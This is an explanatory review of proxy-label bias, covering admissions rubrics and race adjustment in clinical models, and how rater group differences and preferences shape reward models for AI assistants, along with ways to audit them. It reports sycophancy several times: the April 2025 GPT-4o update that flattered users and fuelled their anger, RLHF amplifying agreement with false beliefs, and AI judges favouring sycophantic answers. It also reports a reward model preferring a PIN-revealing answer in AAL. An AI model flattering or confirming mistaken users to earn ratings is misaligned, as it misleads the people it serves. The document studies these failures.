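The comparison gives the rubric an advantage because the researchers built it from the officers' own scoring guide and treated the officers' scores as the truth. They therefore repeated the test with first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who enrolled in 2024, again adding an artificial advantage for men. Rubric models selected students with higher actual grades than embedding models did, and the share of women they selected changed much less as the bias grew. When the researchers judged the admitted classes by applicants' previous grades and test scores, the rubric models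 were competitive but not always best.

Bias can still enter through the weights a model gives to the rubric's items. An applicant's major is a legitimate item on the rubric, so when Isley and colleagues biased the scores in favour of business, economics and engineering majors, the rubric models learned to overvalue those majors. The audit still found almost no gap, and the rubric models admitted more women than the embedding models did. But as the bias grew, the original scores of the classes the rubric models admitted fell, eventually below those of the classes the embedding models admitted.

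This was a severe test, because the researchers switched off the setting that normally keeps weights small for those three majors. Still, the same problem could arise unintentionally. If women do more public service and evaluators underrate women, a model will learn to give public service too little weight. Removing public service from the model would discard relevant information, so the developer needs either better labels or experts who can say how much it should count.

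A rubric's results also depend on the person or model that fills it in. When the researchers swapped the gender cues and had the language model extract the measures again, most differences were close to zero, but a few were detectable. They tested only one family of models, so the differences might be larger with another.

### Adding the group as an input

The previous remedies are meant to keep information about the group away from the model. Some researchers argue that developers should sometimes give the model this information instead, a proposal that has caused a long dispute in medicine, mostly over race.

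Opponents argue that race is a social category and a poor substitute for whatever causes a difference in risk. Siddique, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension*, point out that racial categories are broad and fit people of mixed background badly, and warn that using race in medicine spreads the false idea that it is biological. According to *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, critics say that race-based corrections generally lack a robust scientific basis. The usual example is the race term in eGFR, which could delay referrals and transplants for Black patients.

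Several medical societies have accepted these arguments. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that an American Thoracic Society panel decided in 2023 against considering race when interpreting lung function tests. But removing race from a model is not enough to make it fair. The paper also mentions the care-management algorithm, which disadvantaged Black patients without using race.

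The best argument for including race is that the other inputs may be less accurate for some groups. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) studies this with family history of colorectal cancer. Doctors often collect this history by asking, so it can be missing because the doctor didn't ask or the patient didn't know. Suppose 10% of people in two groups have a family history, but records show it for nine in ten of them in one group and only half in the other. Among people with no recorded history, about 1% of the first group and 5% of the second actually have one. An algorithm that doesn't include group as an input treats the lack of a recorded history as equally strong evidence of lower risk in both groups.

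Zink and colleagues used data on 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than White participants to report a family history (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely not to know theirs (7.2% versus 4.4%), although a slightly higher proportion of them developed the cancer within ten years. After adjustment for age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% in White participants and had no detectable effect in Black participants.

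They then compared an algorithm that used age, sex, family history, screening history and lifestyle with one that added race, both as a separate term and as an adjustment to the effect of family history. The algorithm without race underestimated risk for Black participants and overestimated it for White participants. Adding race brought the predictions closer to the actual rates in both groups. Black participants made up 74.4% of the half at highest predicted risk when race was included and 66.1% when it was left out, so leaving it out could mean less screening for them.

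Ranking improved very little, with the AUC rising from 0.608 to 0.611 among Black participants and barely changing among White participants. Poor records of family history also cannot explain most of the benefit. Among people who reported no family history, Black participants had 38% higher odds of cancer than White participants. Even if a tenth of those Black participants had an unrecorded family history that raised their odds by 80%, the average odds would rise by only about 8%. Zink and colleagues say the remaining difference probably reflects other factors, such as screening, access to care and the environment.

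Critics would ask why the algorithm doesn't directly use the factors that race stands in for. Siddique and colleagues considered a related question for a checklist to assess clinical models, which was whether a model avoids using race in place of something developers could measure more accurately. Nine experts rated their agreement with each of eleven proposed questions on a ten-point scale. This one averaged 7.5, and its ratings varied more than those of any other question. Zink and colleagues found that their results held after they added education, income and insurance, so the measured factors available to them did not replace race.

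The effect of adding the group as an input depends on whether the problem lies in the label or in another input. When the label is sound but another input is less reliable for one group, the model can give that input less weight for that group. But if the label has a group offset, adding the group makes the offset easier to learn. This happened when race was added to the model trained on health-care costs, and the gap in illness between Black and White patients with the same score widened. Zink and colleagues likewise warn that race adjustment may not help when the label is biased.

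A recorded cancer is an imperfect label because some cancers go undiagnosed. If doctors miss more cancers in Black patients, the race term would be too small but would still have the correct sign. When the label was cost, the sign was reversed because Black patients cost less than equally sick White patients. When both the label and an input are unreliable, the weight on group membership reflects both errors, and a developer has to correct the label before that weight can help.

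## How ratings and preferences carry group traits into a reward model

Developers of AI assistants face the same labelling problem as hospitals. The developers have no record of how good each possible answer is, so they train on people's ratings. Groups can differ in how they rate, but some of these differences cancel out during training and don't affect the assistant.

### How an assistant learns from ratings

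A language model first learns from a large body of text and then from examples of good answers. Developers then have it write new answers, score them, and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company combines several scores at this stage, including scores for whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

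People can rate a single answer, for example by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, or compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A model writes too many answers during training for people to judge them all, so developers fit a reward model that predicts people's judgements from the text of the prompt and the answer.

For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y) and assumes that

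P(y preferred to y') = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y')), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−t)

If two answers have equal scores, people choose each half the time. An answer that leads by one point wins 73% of the time, and one that leads by two points wins 88%. Developers adjust the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible.

They then train the assistant to earn high scores without drifting too far from the original model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as

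maximise: average r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's answers have moved from those of the original. A larger β means more pressure to earn a high score. The ideal solution is

new probability of y = original probability of y × e^(β r(x, y)) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. With β = 1, an answer that scores one point more than another becomes 2.7 times as likely relative to it.

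Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the assistant directly on comparisons. Others leave the assistant unchanged, have it write N answers to each prompt and show the user the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N.

The target condition here is that an answer is good, and the proxy label is its rating or preference. A group offset exists if one group rates equally good answers lower than another group does.

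### Raters, prompt writers and the people a text is about

Group traits in the data can belong to raters, prompt writers or the people a text is about. Raters may be strict or lenient. Prompt writers choose the topic and dialect, and an assistant often replies in a similar style. A text can also be about a group that includes neither the rater nor the prompt writer. For example, a rater may judge a joke about women more harshly than the same joke about men.

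One person can fill more than one of these roles. When a ChatGPT user gives a response a thumbs up or down, the rater is also the prompt writer, so if one group rates more strictly, its lower ratings go to conversations on that group's topics and in its dialect. Safety datasets often separate the two roles by paying people to judge conversations that others wrote. A developer who records only the raters' demographics can check whether groups of raters differ, but not whether all raters treat texts about one group differently.

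### Which offsets cancel

Suppose that a person's rating is the quality of the answer plus a constant that depends on the person's group:

rating = q(x, y) + b(a)

If one person compares two answers, the constant b(a) is the same for both, so it cancels and the difference between the ratings is q(x, y) − q(x, y'). A strict group and a lenient group with the same tastes will therefore produce the same preference labels.

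The constant can also cancel when developers train on single ratings. Suppose the reward model can infer the user's group from the prompt. If that group gives fewer thumbs-up, the model learns to lower the score of every answer to that prompt by the same amount. Every answer then loses the same share of its weight in the formula for the new probabilities, and dividing by Z restores the total, so the assistant behaves exactly as it would have without the constant.

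The offset leaks into the assistant if the reward model attributes it to the answer instead. Suppose that group 1 gives a thumbs-up to 80% of answers and group 2 to 60%, and that neither group cares whether an answer is formal or informal. Group 2 writes more informal prompts, so it receives more informal answers. Each group rates 100 answers:

| | Formal answers | Informal answers |
|---|---|---|
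| Group 1 | 72 of 90 thumbs-up | 8 of 10 thumbs-up |
| Group 2 | 18 of 30 thumbs-up | 42 of 70 thumbs-up |
| Both groups | 90 of 120 (75%) | 50 of 80 (62.5%) |

A reward model that is given only the answers will score formal ones higher, as if people preferred them. If its scores are log-odds, the gap is 0.59 points. An assistant that originally used each style half the time would write formally 64% of the time after training with β = 1, and 95% of the time with β = 5. Group 2 would then get formal answers to nearly everything because its members are strict raters, although they like informal answers just as much. The same could happen with a dialect or a topic, and auditors can check for it by scoring the same answer in two dialects.

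A diagnostic model that can recognise the group from its inputs can reproduce the group offset, but a reward model that recognises the group from the prompt can assign the offset to the prompt, so that it cancels when answers to the same prompt are compared. The offset can still affect the comparison when the prompt doesn't fully reveal the group and the answers reveal more about it.

Comparisons do not remove every difference between groups. If a developer builds pairs from single ratings by different people, an answer rated by a lenient user will beat an equally good one rated by a strict user. Comparisons also preserve rating offsets that depend on the answer. If group 2 marks down only informal answers, its comparisons will also count informality against an answer. Group 2 then differs in taste and not just in strictness, and whether its labels are biased depends on what the developer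 means by a good answer.

A reward model can also apply one group's preferences to another group based on the topic of a prompt. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PRISM-X* that people's prompts are loosely correlated with their preferences, so a model trained on everyone's comparisons can learn to associate certain preferences with certain prompts. If most people who ask about elections are older and prefer long answers, a younger person who asks about an election will get a long answer too.

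Even a constant offset in ratings matters when a system uses their absolute level. For example, a safety filter that blocks every answer above a fixed harm score will block more answers if it was trained on stricter raters' scores.

### Evidence that raters differ by group

The PRISM dataset links ratings of AI answers to detailed profiles of the people who gave them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, and the researchers asked them to have some conversations about their values and some about controversial subjects. For each opening prompt, participants saw up to four answers and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

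Groups differed in what they asked about. The researchers sorted the prompts into 22 topics and estimated how age, gender, ethnicity, religion and region of birth affected the chance of choosing each topic. After controlling for conversation type, they found that 11% of the estimates were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Older people asked more about elections and travel, women and non-binary people asked more about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, and Americans asked more about abortion than people from any other region.

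The topics still overlapped heavily. Of the small clusters of similar prompts, 84% were at least as demographically mixed as a random sample would be. A reward model could therefore guess a user's group from the topic only roughly, and an offset can leak into the model when the guess is partial.

Groups also ranked the models differently. Compared with the overall ranking of the 21 models, one model dropped seven places among participants in Asia, another rose seven places among those in Africa, and a third fell four places among those in the United States. These are the most extreme shifts, and some may be noise, since random samples of 100 people also gave noticeably different rankings. Differences in what participants from each region talked about could also explain part of the shifts, because some models did much better on controversial subjects than in ordinary conversation.

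Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting a group of 100 people from the US sample choose one model for everyone. An all-white group's choice suited the US population as a whole better than a representative group's choice, but it suited non-white people worse. No model was the favourite of a majority, and the most popular one won only 45% of the time against three others.

Safety ratings allow a more controlled comparison because everyone can judge the same texts. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 104 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations between a chatbot and people trying to provoke it. White raters agreed with one another on the most common answer more often than other groups did, and multiracial raters did so less often. Latine raters scored highest on a different measure of agreement. Agreement within a group doesn't measure how strict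 the group is, so these results do not establish a group offset.

In 30% of the conversations, the company's safety experts chose "unsafe" while most of the crowd chose "safe". The reverse happened in 4%. A developer's choice between experts and ordinary users as raters can therefore change about a third of the labels, even before anyone considers demographics.

Groups may also use the same rating scale differently. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*, studied ratings of AI-generated images on a harm scale from 0 to 4, with raters grouped by ethnicity, age and gender. They tested whether trained experts were more likely to have judged an image unsafe when its score was higher. This relation was weakest among Latinx and East Asian raters. For East Asian raters, the share of images that experts judged unsafe did not rise consistently between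 scores of 1 and 3. These raters still told safe images from unsafe ones about as well as other groups.

Adding a constant to one group's scores would not correct a difference like this, because the size of the error changes along the scale. A reward model trained to predict the exact score would learn distinctions between 1, 2 and 3 that mean different things in different groups.

When Mishra and colleagues replaced the experts' judgements with those of the rest of the crowd, Black raters stood out instead. The researchers suggest that the crowd may miss harms that historically marginalised groups perceive, and that the experts' guidelines may have covered those harms. The choice of reference determines which group appears to be wrong, as it does with a biased second measure in medicine.

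Other evidence suggests that groups often agree. For *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 people on everyday dilemmas, such as whether a manager whose team is worried about layoffs should admit to sharing that fear. Each dilemma had two possible actions, one of which showed more of a trait such as empathy or assertiveness. The table gives the share of judgements in favour of that action.

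| Trait | Women | Men | England | United States | Age 18–34 | Age 55 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertiveness | 49% | 49% | 49% | 49% | 51% | 48% |
| Emotion regulation | 47% | 48% | 50% | 46% | 48% | 51% |
| Empathy | 41% | 43% | 42% | 42% | 47% | 42% |
| Impulsiveness | 42% | 42% | 43% | 41% | 43% | 41% |

Men and women never differed by more than two percentage points. The largest gap between age groups was six points, for empathy, between people aged 18–34 and those aged 45–54.

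Groups with matching averages could still disagree about particular dilemmas. For example, women might favour the empathetic action more often in family disputes, and men might do so more often in workplace dilemmas. Most of the raters came from the United States and the United Kingdom, so the study is a weak test of differences between cultures.

The *PRISM-X* experiment tested how much an assistant improves when it is tuned to each user's preferences. Two years after the original study, 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries compared four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings together, and another had also learned a separate profile for each person from that person's ratings. On the first answer, participants chose the individually tuned model 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, and the untuned one 22.0%.

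Most of the improvement thus came from preferences that the participants shared, or at least ones that the method could learn without information about the user. The fourth model received a written description of the user based on demographics, with or without past ratings. Participants chose it only 17.7% of the time, less often than the untuned model, although Kirk and colleagues found that its shorter answers explained much of this low rate.

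These results suggest that groups differ more over harm and controversial subjects than over everyday advice. However, the results come from different studies, so differences in method could also explain the contrast. Researchers could test this within the PRISM data, because the same participants held both ordinary and controversial conversations.

### Different readings of "helpful"

Two raters can disagree about which answer is more helpful because they understand the word differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user has just lost a job, and one answer explains how to claim unemployment benefit while the other offers sympathy. The raters may agree about which answer is more informative and which is kinder, but still disagree about which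 is more helpful.

If two groups understand a word in the rating instructions differently, their ratings will differ even if they want the same things from an assistant. Educational tests have the same problem, called differential item functioning, when a question is harder for one group than for another group of equal ability. The remedy would be to change the instructions, whereas a real difference in values might call for assistants that adapt to their users.

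Asking people to rate the same answer twice would not reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent ratings. A developer could instead ask about each quality separately, as some rubrics do. If two groups agree on how informative and how supportive each answer is but disagree on which is more helpful, they either interpret "helpful" differently or weight the two qualities differently. The ratings alone can't always distinguish these explanations, so Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend interviewing raters about how they interpret the criteria.

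The evidence that groups interpret survey questions differently comes mostly from other fields. The experiments in *Position* measure how often people contradict themselves, which is a related weakness. In the PRISM data, the researchers found 44 cases in which one person's scores for the same response to the same prompt differed by at least 15 points. They judged that the person had no real opinion to express in 25 of these cases. One participant scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions.

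In a second dataset, people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. The less consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Random noise would have left the average unchanged, so the inconsistency was at least partly systematic.

Demographic traits explained almost none of the variation in raters' consistency, although small effects remain possible. A developer therefore can't use demographics to pick out unreliable raters, and differences in reliability are unlikely to explain large differences between groups.

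### The April 2025 GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

Among other changes, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that this probably made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and did not publish an experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data.

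A new signal can reverse which answer scores higher even if the old signal stays the same. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above an agreeable answer, while the thumbs signal scores the agreeable answer 1.5 points higher. If the main signal has 70% of the weight, the correction leads by 0.7 − 0.45, or 0.25 points. If each signal has half the weight, the agreeable answer leads by 0.25 points. Because the thumbs signal favours one answer to a prompt over another, it does not cancel out as a constant offset would.

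OpenAI's checks before the release included a trial with a small number of users, which measured success partly by thumbs ratings and by which answers users preferred. The results looked good. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on those results. It had validated the model partly against the same kind of label it had trained on, as developers of clinical models often do.

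The case shows that a flawed proxy can change the behaviour of a widely used assistant. It is not evidence of demographic bias, because OpenAI's account does not compare ratings from different groups of users, and nothing in it suggests that the problem came from one group.

### How optimisation amplifies a tilt in preferences

A small preference for agreeable answers can become a large change in behaviour. Shapira and colleagues worked out how this happens when a user states a false belief and the model can either agree with it or correct it. Let p be the share of the original model's answers that agree. Let m(agree) be the average of e^(βr) over its agreeing answers, and m(correct) the average over the others. Training changes the share that agrees by

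p × (1 − p) × [m(agree) − m(correct)] / Z

Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m(agree) is larger than m(correct). If the original model never agrees with the false belief, p is zero and the rate of agreement stays at zero.

Suppose the original model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores 0.5 points more than every correcting one. By the Bradley–Terry formula, raters would then prefer the agreeing answer in 62% of comparisons. With these preferences fixed, training with β = 1 raises the share of agreeing answers from 30% to 41%, and training with β = 4, which puts more pressure on the model to earn a high score, raises it to 76%.

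How far the reward favours agreement depends on comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences, the average score gap equals the average log-odds that the agreeing answer wins. This average can be negative even when the agreeing answer wins most comparisons. For example, if it wins 60% of the time against nine out of ten corrections but only 1% of the time against the tenth, it wins 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds are still slightly negative (−0.09), so weak optimisation would make agreement less common. With stronger optimisation, the highest-scoring answers matter most, and agreement can become more common instead.

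Shapira and colleagues tested the theory on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a correct one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they used best-of-N, increasing N made the model agree with the user's mistake more often on those questions and less often on the rest.

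The *PRISM-X* experiment found a similar change in models trained on real people's preferences. On a scale from 1 to 10, the tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy and 0.63 points higher for seeking a personal relationship with the user. Participants also gave higher ratings to answers with these traits. Among answers of the same length, each extra point of sycophancy went with a rating about two points higher out of 100.

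The formula applies to any feature of an answer, not just agreement. If a group offset makes a reward model score formal answers slightly higher, stronger optimisation will make them much more common, as in the two-group example. This follows from the mathematics, but the experiments by Shapira and colleagues tested agreement, not a group trait.

One of their conjectures does connect the two subjects. They suggest that reward models may become more sycophantic when people rate answers to their own prompts, because someone who holds a false belief tends to prefer answers that agree with it. If a misconception is more common in one group, that group's ratings would then train the assistant to confirm it. Having other people rate the answers would weaken this effect, unless they share the misconception.

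### Where preference data favour agreement

Agreeing with a user is often correct, so a general preference for agreement in the data would not prove a preference for flattery. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader on three datasets of human comparisons to judge whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each answer supported it. In HH-RLHF, paid workers talked with a model and chose the more helpful of two answers to their messages. In Chatbot Arena, users of a public website voted on answers from competing models. In Community Alignment, which was designed to capture diverse values, people in five countries chose among four answers.

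The researchers calculated how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one, minus how often it was the less agreeable one. Ties were the most common result in every dataset.

| Type of claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 points | +8.6 points | +1.5 points |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or personal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
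| Invalid moral or personal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, people favoured agreement more when a factual claim was valid than when a moral or personal claim was invalid. In Chatbot Arena, the preference for agreement was largest for invalid moral or personal claims. As the stakes rose, the preference for agreement grew from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena but fell from 12.5 to 2.9 points in HH-RLHF.

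Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that people do not generally reward flattery, and that any preference for it depends on the claim, the user and the instructions to raters. This fits the finding that reward models favoured agreement with a mistake on only a minority of questions. But even when raters judge well, a reward model may learn that agreement is good in general, because raters will often be right to prefer agreement if most claims in a dataset are valid.

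The results do little to test the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. HH-RLHF workers and Chatbot Arena voters both did this, but only the voters strongly preferred agreement on invalid moral or personal claims. The datasets differ in their raters, prompts and instructions, so comparing them can't show which of these matters most, or whether the raters' countries help explain why Community Alignment shows almost no tilt.

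## Auditing and correcting a reward label

A developer can audit ratings in much the same order as a clinical label. The developer records who rated and under what instructions, tests whether the rating questions work the same way across groups, scores paired texts that differ only in a group cue, and compares the scores with expert or verifiable judgments. The developer then tests the trained assistant, because training can cancel or amplify an offset in the reward model.

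### Recording who rated, and how

*Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), a study of how people judge written and spoken answers, provides an example of what to record. Participants reported their age, gender, race, ethnicity, birthplace, education, employment, country, languages and time zone. The researchers also logged how long each decision took, which answer came first and how many comparisons the participant had already made. Ratings depended on the order of the answers, their length and the comparison's position in the session. If one group of raters works longer sessions than another, such effects can be mistaken for a difference in taste.

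The format of the question also affects a model's judgments. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test in which Vohra and Ravikiran had language models judge job, loan and medical triage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons was significant after correction for multiple testing, but asking for a ranking instead of a rating had effects comparable in size to those of the names.

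Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs before anyone can check its ratings. Repeated items reveal people who have no stable opinion, reworded items reveal opinions that depend on phrasing, and random ordering reveals people who favour whichever answer comes first. A developer also needs data on raters' traits and several questions about the same quality to find out whether groups interpret the questions differently. A dataset with only one thumbs-up or thumbs-down per answer doesn't allow that group comparison.

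Each rater belongs to several groups, so a preference that seems to come from age may come from ethnicity or politics. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) separates these with a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which jointly estimates an overall score for each assistant and an adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. Because the model adds these adjustments together, it can't represent a preference specific to one combination of traits, such as one held by young Democrats but not by young people or Democrats in general.

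### Testing whether rating questions work alike

Psychologists call the property that a developer wants here measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) explains it with a standard model of a test question:

score = intercept + loading × trait + noise

The loading is how much the score rises when the trait rises by one unit. Strong invariance requires the intercept and loading to be the same in every group, while a weaker form requires only equal loadings. A difference in intercepts adds a constant offset that cancels when the same person compares two answers, but a difference in loadings remains because it changes how much a given improvement in the answer raises the score.

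To test whether a question works the same way in two groups, the developer fits one model that assumes it does and another that allows it to differ, then checks whether the second fits significantly better. *Delegation Asymmetry in Agentic Recommender Systems* (2026) did this with seven survey questions about AI agents in online dating, which people answered in English or in another language. Two of the seven questions worked differently in the two language groups.

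On the two faulty questions, English respondents needed to be more receptive to an agent before they chose anything above the lowest answer. They were also more receptive on average. These effects offset each other, so when the researchers used a model that assumed the questions worked the same way in both languages, they found almost no difference between the groups (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.22). When they let the two questions work differently in each language, the English group's estimated average receptivity rose to 0.20. Adding up the seven answers would have hidden both effects.

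The same study compared men and women and found only one faulty question, which was not part of its main measure. The gender gap in that measure therefore probably reflects a real difference. As with educational tests, this conclusion holds only if at least some of the questions are fair.

### Scoring paired texts

A developer can test a reward model by giving it two versions of a text that differ only in a group cue. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) did this in *Rejected Dialects* for African American Language (AAL), a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 items from a standard benchmark, each with a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected answer, and used software to rewrite all three texts in AAL. The software followed rules that AAL speakers had checked.

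The researchers counted how often each of 17 reward models scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. In mainstream English, accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%. In African American Language (AAL), it was lower for every model, by four percentage points on average and seven at most. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17. One model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but favoured an answer that gave a PIN when the same request was in AAL.

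All 17 models also scored the mainstream English version of each answer higher than the version in African American Language (AAL). On 2,365 pairs written by people rather than software, however, only six models significantly favoured mainstream English, while nine significantly favoured AAL. Awkward wording in the software's rewrites may explain part of the first result, and it could also explain some of the loss of accuracy, which was measured on such rewrites too. In an earlier evaluation, AAL-speaking students gave texts from one of the rewriting tools an average of 3.0 out of 5 for naturalness. The human-written pairs are also limited, because they came without prompts and had to be scored without them.

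*The Dialect Tax* (Elle, 2026) gave ten reward models reasoning problems in mainstream English and in AAL, with the same correct answer for both versions. The table shows how much higher the answer scored when the problem was in mainstream English.

| Task | Average difference in score |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

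The differences were small compared with the spread of scores, but their direction changed between tasks for all ten models. For one family of models, the average difference also changed direction, from +0.41 to −0.19, after the underlying language model was tuned to follow instructions.

A single average would hide these differences between tasks. Weighting the four tasks equally gives an average gap of +0.06, and a test set with three planning problems for every algorithm problem would give almost exactly zero. A correction based on the average could also do harm. Adding 0.06 to every score for an AAL prompt would shrink the gap on algorithms from 0.43 to 0.37 but widen the gap on planning, where AAL prompts already score higher, from 0.14 to 0.20. Developers should therefore report each task separately. If they need a summary, they should weight the tasks by how often users ask for them.

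The two studies also measure different things. Elle kept the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the question, which can't show whether the dialect shifts every answer's score equally. An equal shift cancels in training. The accuracy test by Mire and colleagues measures whether the ranking of two answers changes, which is closer to what affects the assistant. Suppose a correct answer scores 2.0 and a wrong one 1.0 when the prompt is in mainstream English. If they score 1.2 and 1.8 when it is in AAL, the average is still 1.5, but training will favour the wrong answer. An audit of a prompt cue therefore needs at least two answers for each prompt.

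In a third test, the reward models tended to favour answers in mainstream English even when the prompt was in AAL. Because this preference is between answers, it does not cancel and would push an assistant towards mainstream English. Whether that is a fault depends on how AAL speakers want an assistant to reply, and Mire and colleagues call for work with AAL communities to find out.

### Choosing and checking the cue

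An audit's result can depend on which cue signals the demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites a study by Tonneau and colleagues of 14.8 million prompts, in which different cues for the same group, such as a name or a dialect, changed models' responses in only partly overlapping ways. The size and direction of the apparent bias varied with the cue. Single words are especially poor cues. When Elle gave reward models one word or word fragment at a time, those found only in dialect texts scored 0.55 points higher on average than those found only in mainstream texts, although full AAL problems often scored lower.

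When a language model rewrites a text to change a cue, it may change other things too. To deal with this, *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, by Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), has a language model rewrite an answer to exaggerate one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove it. The researchers compare the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so any polish that the rewriting adds appears in both.

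Developers can apply the same approach to images. *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) used reward models for image generators to score closely matched pictures of people who differed mainly in race or gender. Gender affected the score most when the prompt named an occupation, and the size of the effect correlated with the proportions of men and women in that job in the United States.

### Whose opinions reward models match

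On contested questions there is no correct answer to test against, but a developer can ask which people's answers a reward model favours. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models 493 questions from US opinion surveys, scored every answer option, and turned the scores into shares:

share of option c = e^(score of c) / sum of e^(score) over all options

Elle then compared these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups. Alignment ranges from 0, when the shares are as different as possible, to 1, when they are identical.

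The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education. People with incomes under $30,000 also ranked well, while some religious groups and people with more extreme political views ranked poorly. The ranking of groups was similar across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. It was most consistent for income groups (0.91) and barely consistent for citizenship (0.05).

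Some of this pattern could come from how alignment is measured. A reward model that scores the options about equally gives them nearly equal shares, which best match the most evenly divided group. On a question with two options, equal shares have an alignment of 0.95 with a group that splits 55 to 45, but 0.70 with one that splits 80 to 20. A developer can check for this by calculating how well equal shares match each group.

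Elle also tried to make the models match particular groups better by adding to the prompt a short self-description, an instruction to answer as a member of the group, or a survey question about the trait with its answer. All three had only small effects, and most models matched the groups better without them. On a separate test of stereotypes, the added text made two of five models more likely to favour the stereotyped option and one less likely.

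A likely reason is that the added text changes every option's score by a similar amount, which cancels in the formula. The text would help only if it changed which option scores highest. A reward model could learn to do that from comparisons in which people with different stated traits chose differently, but few preference datasets record raters' traits. Most of the data date from late 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

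### Comparing scores with human and verifiable judgments

A reward model's preference for a feature of an answer is a fault only if people lack good reason to share it. Bharadwaj and colleagues therefore collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs for every feature they tested. Reward models chose the answer with a list or similar structure 89.5% of the time, but disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than half of the pairs. Averaged over five features, the disagreement rate was 39.4%.

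Adding training pairs in which the exaggerated answer was the rejected one reduced disagreement to 32.5%. It also reduced the average gap between how often models and people favoured the exaggerated answer from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. The study covered only style, so the improvement may not carry over to dialect or gender cues.

AI judges are a risky substitute for people in this step. In the same study, three commercial models chose the more sycophantic answer 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

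People can also agree on a wrong answer, so part of the comparison should use questions with verifiable answers, such as mathematics problems or coding tasks that can be checked by running the code. The developer checks whether the correct answer still scores higher with each group cue. Experts can judge answers that nobody can verify, although they often apply different standards of safety from ordinary raters, as the chatbot ratings described earlier showed.

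### Testing the trained assistant

Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* that ordinary reinforcement learning improved an assistant's answers overall but widened the gap in quality between prompts that differed only in race or gender. Their reward model scored the same answer higher when the prompt described a white person or a man. This advantage was larger for answers the assistant had written for those prompts, so unlike a constant, it would not fully cancel.

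GRPO, a common training method, scores several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the others, which removes any constant added to the scores of all answers to that prompt. But the reward model may give higher scores to sympathetic answers for one group and to brief instructions for another. The assistant then learns to answer the two prompts differently, because GRPO never compares answers across them.

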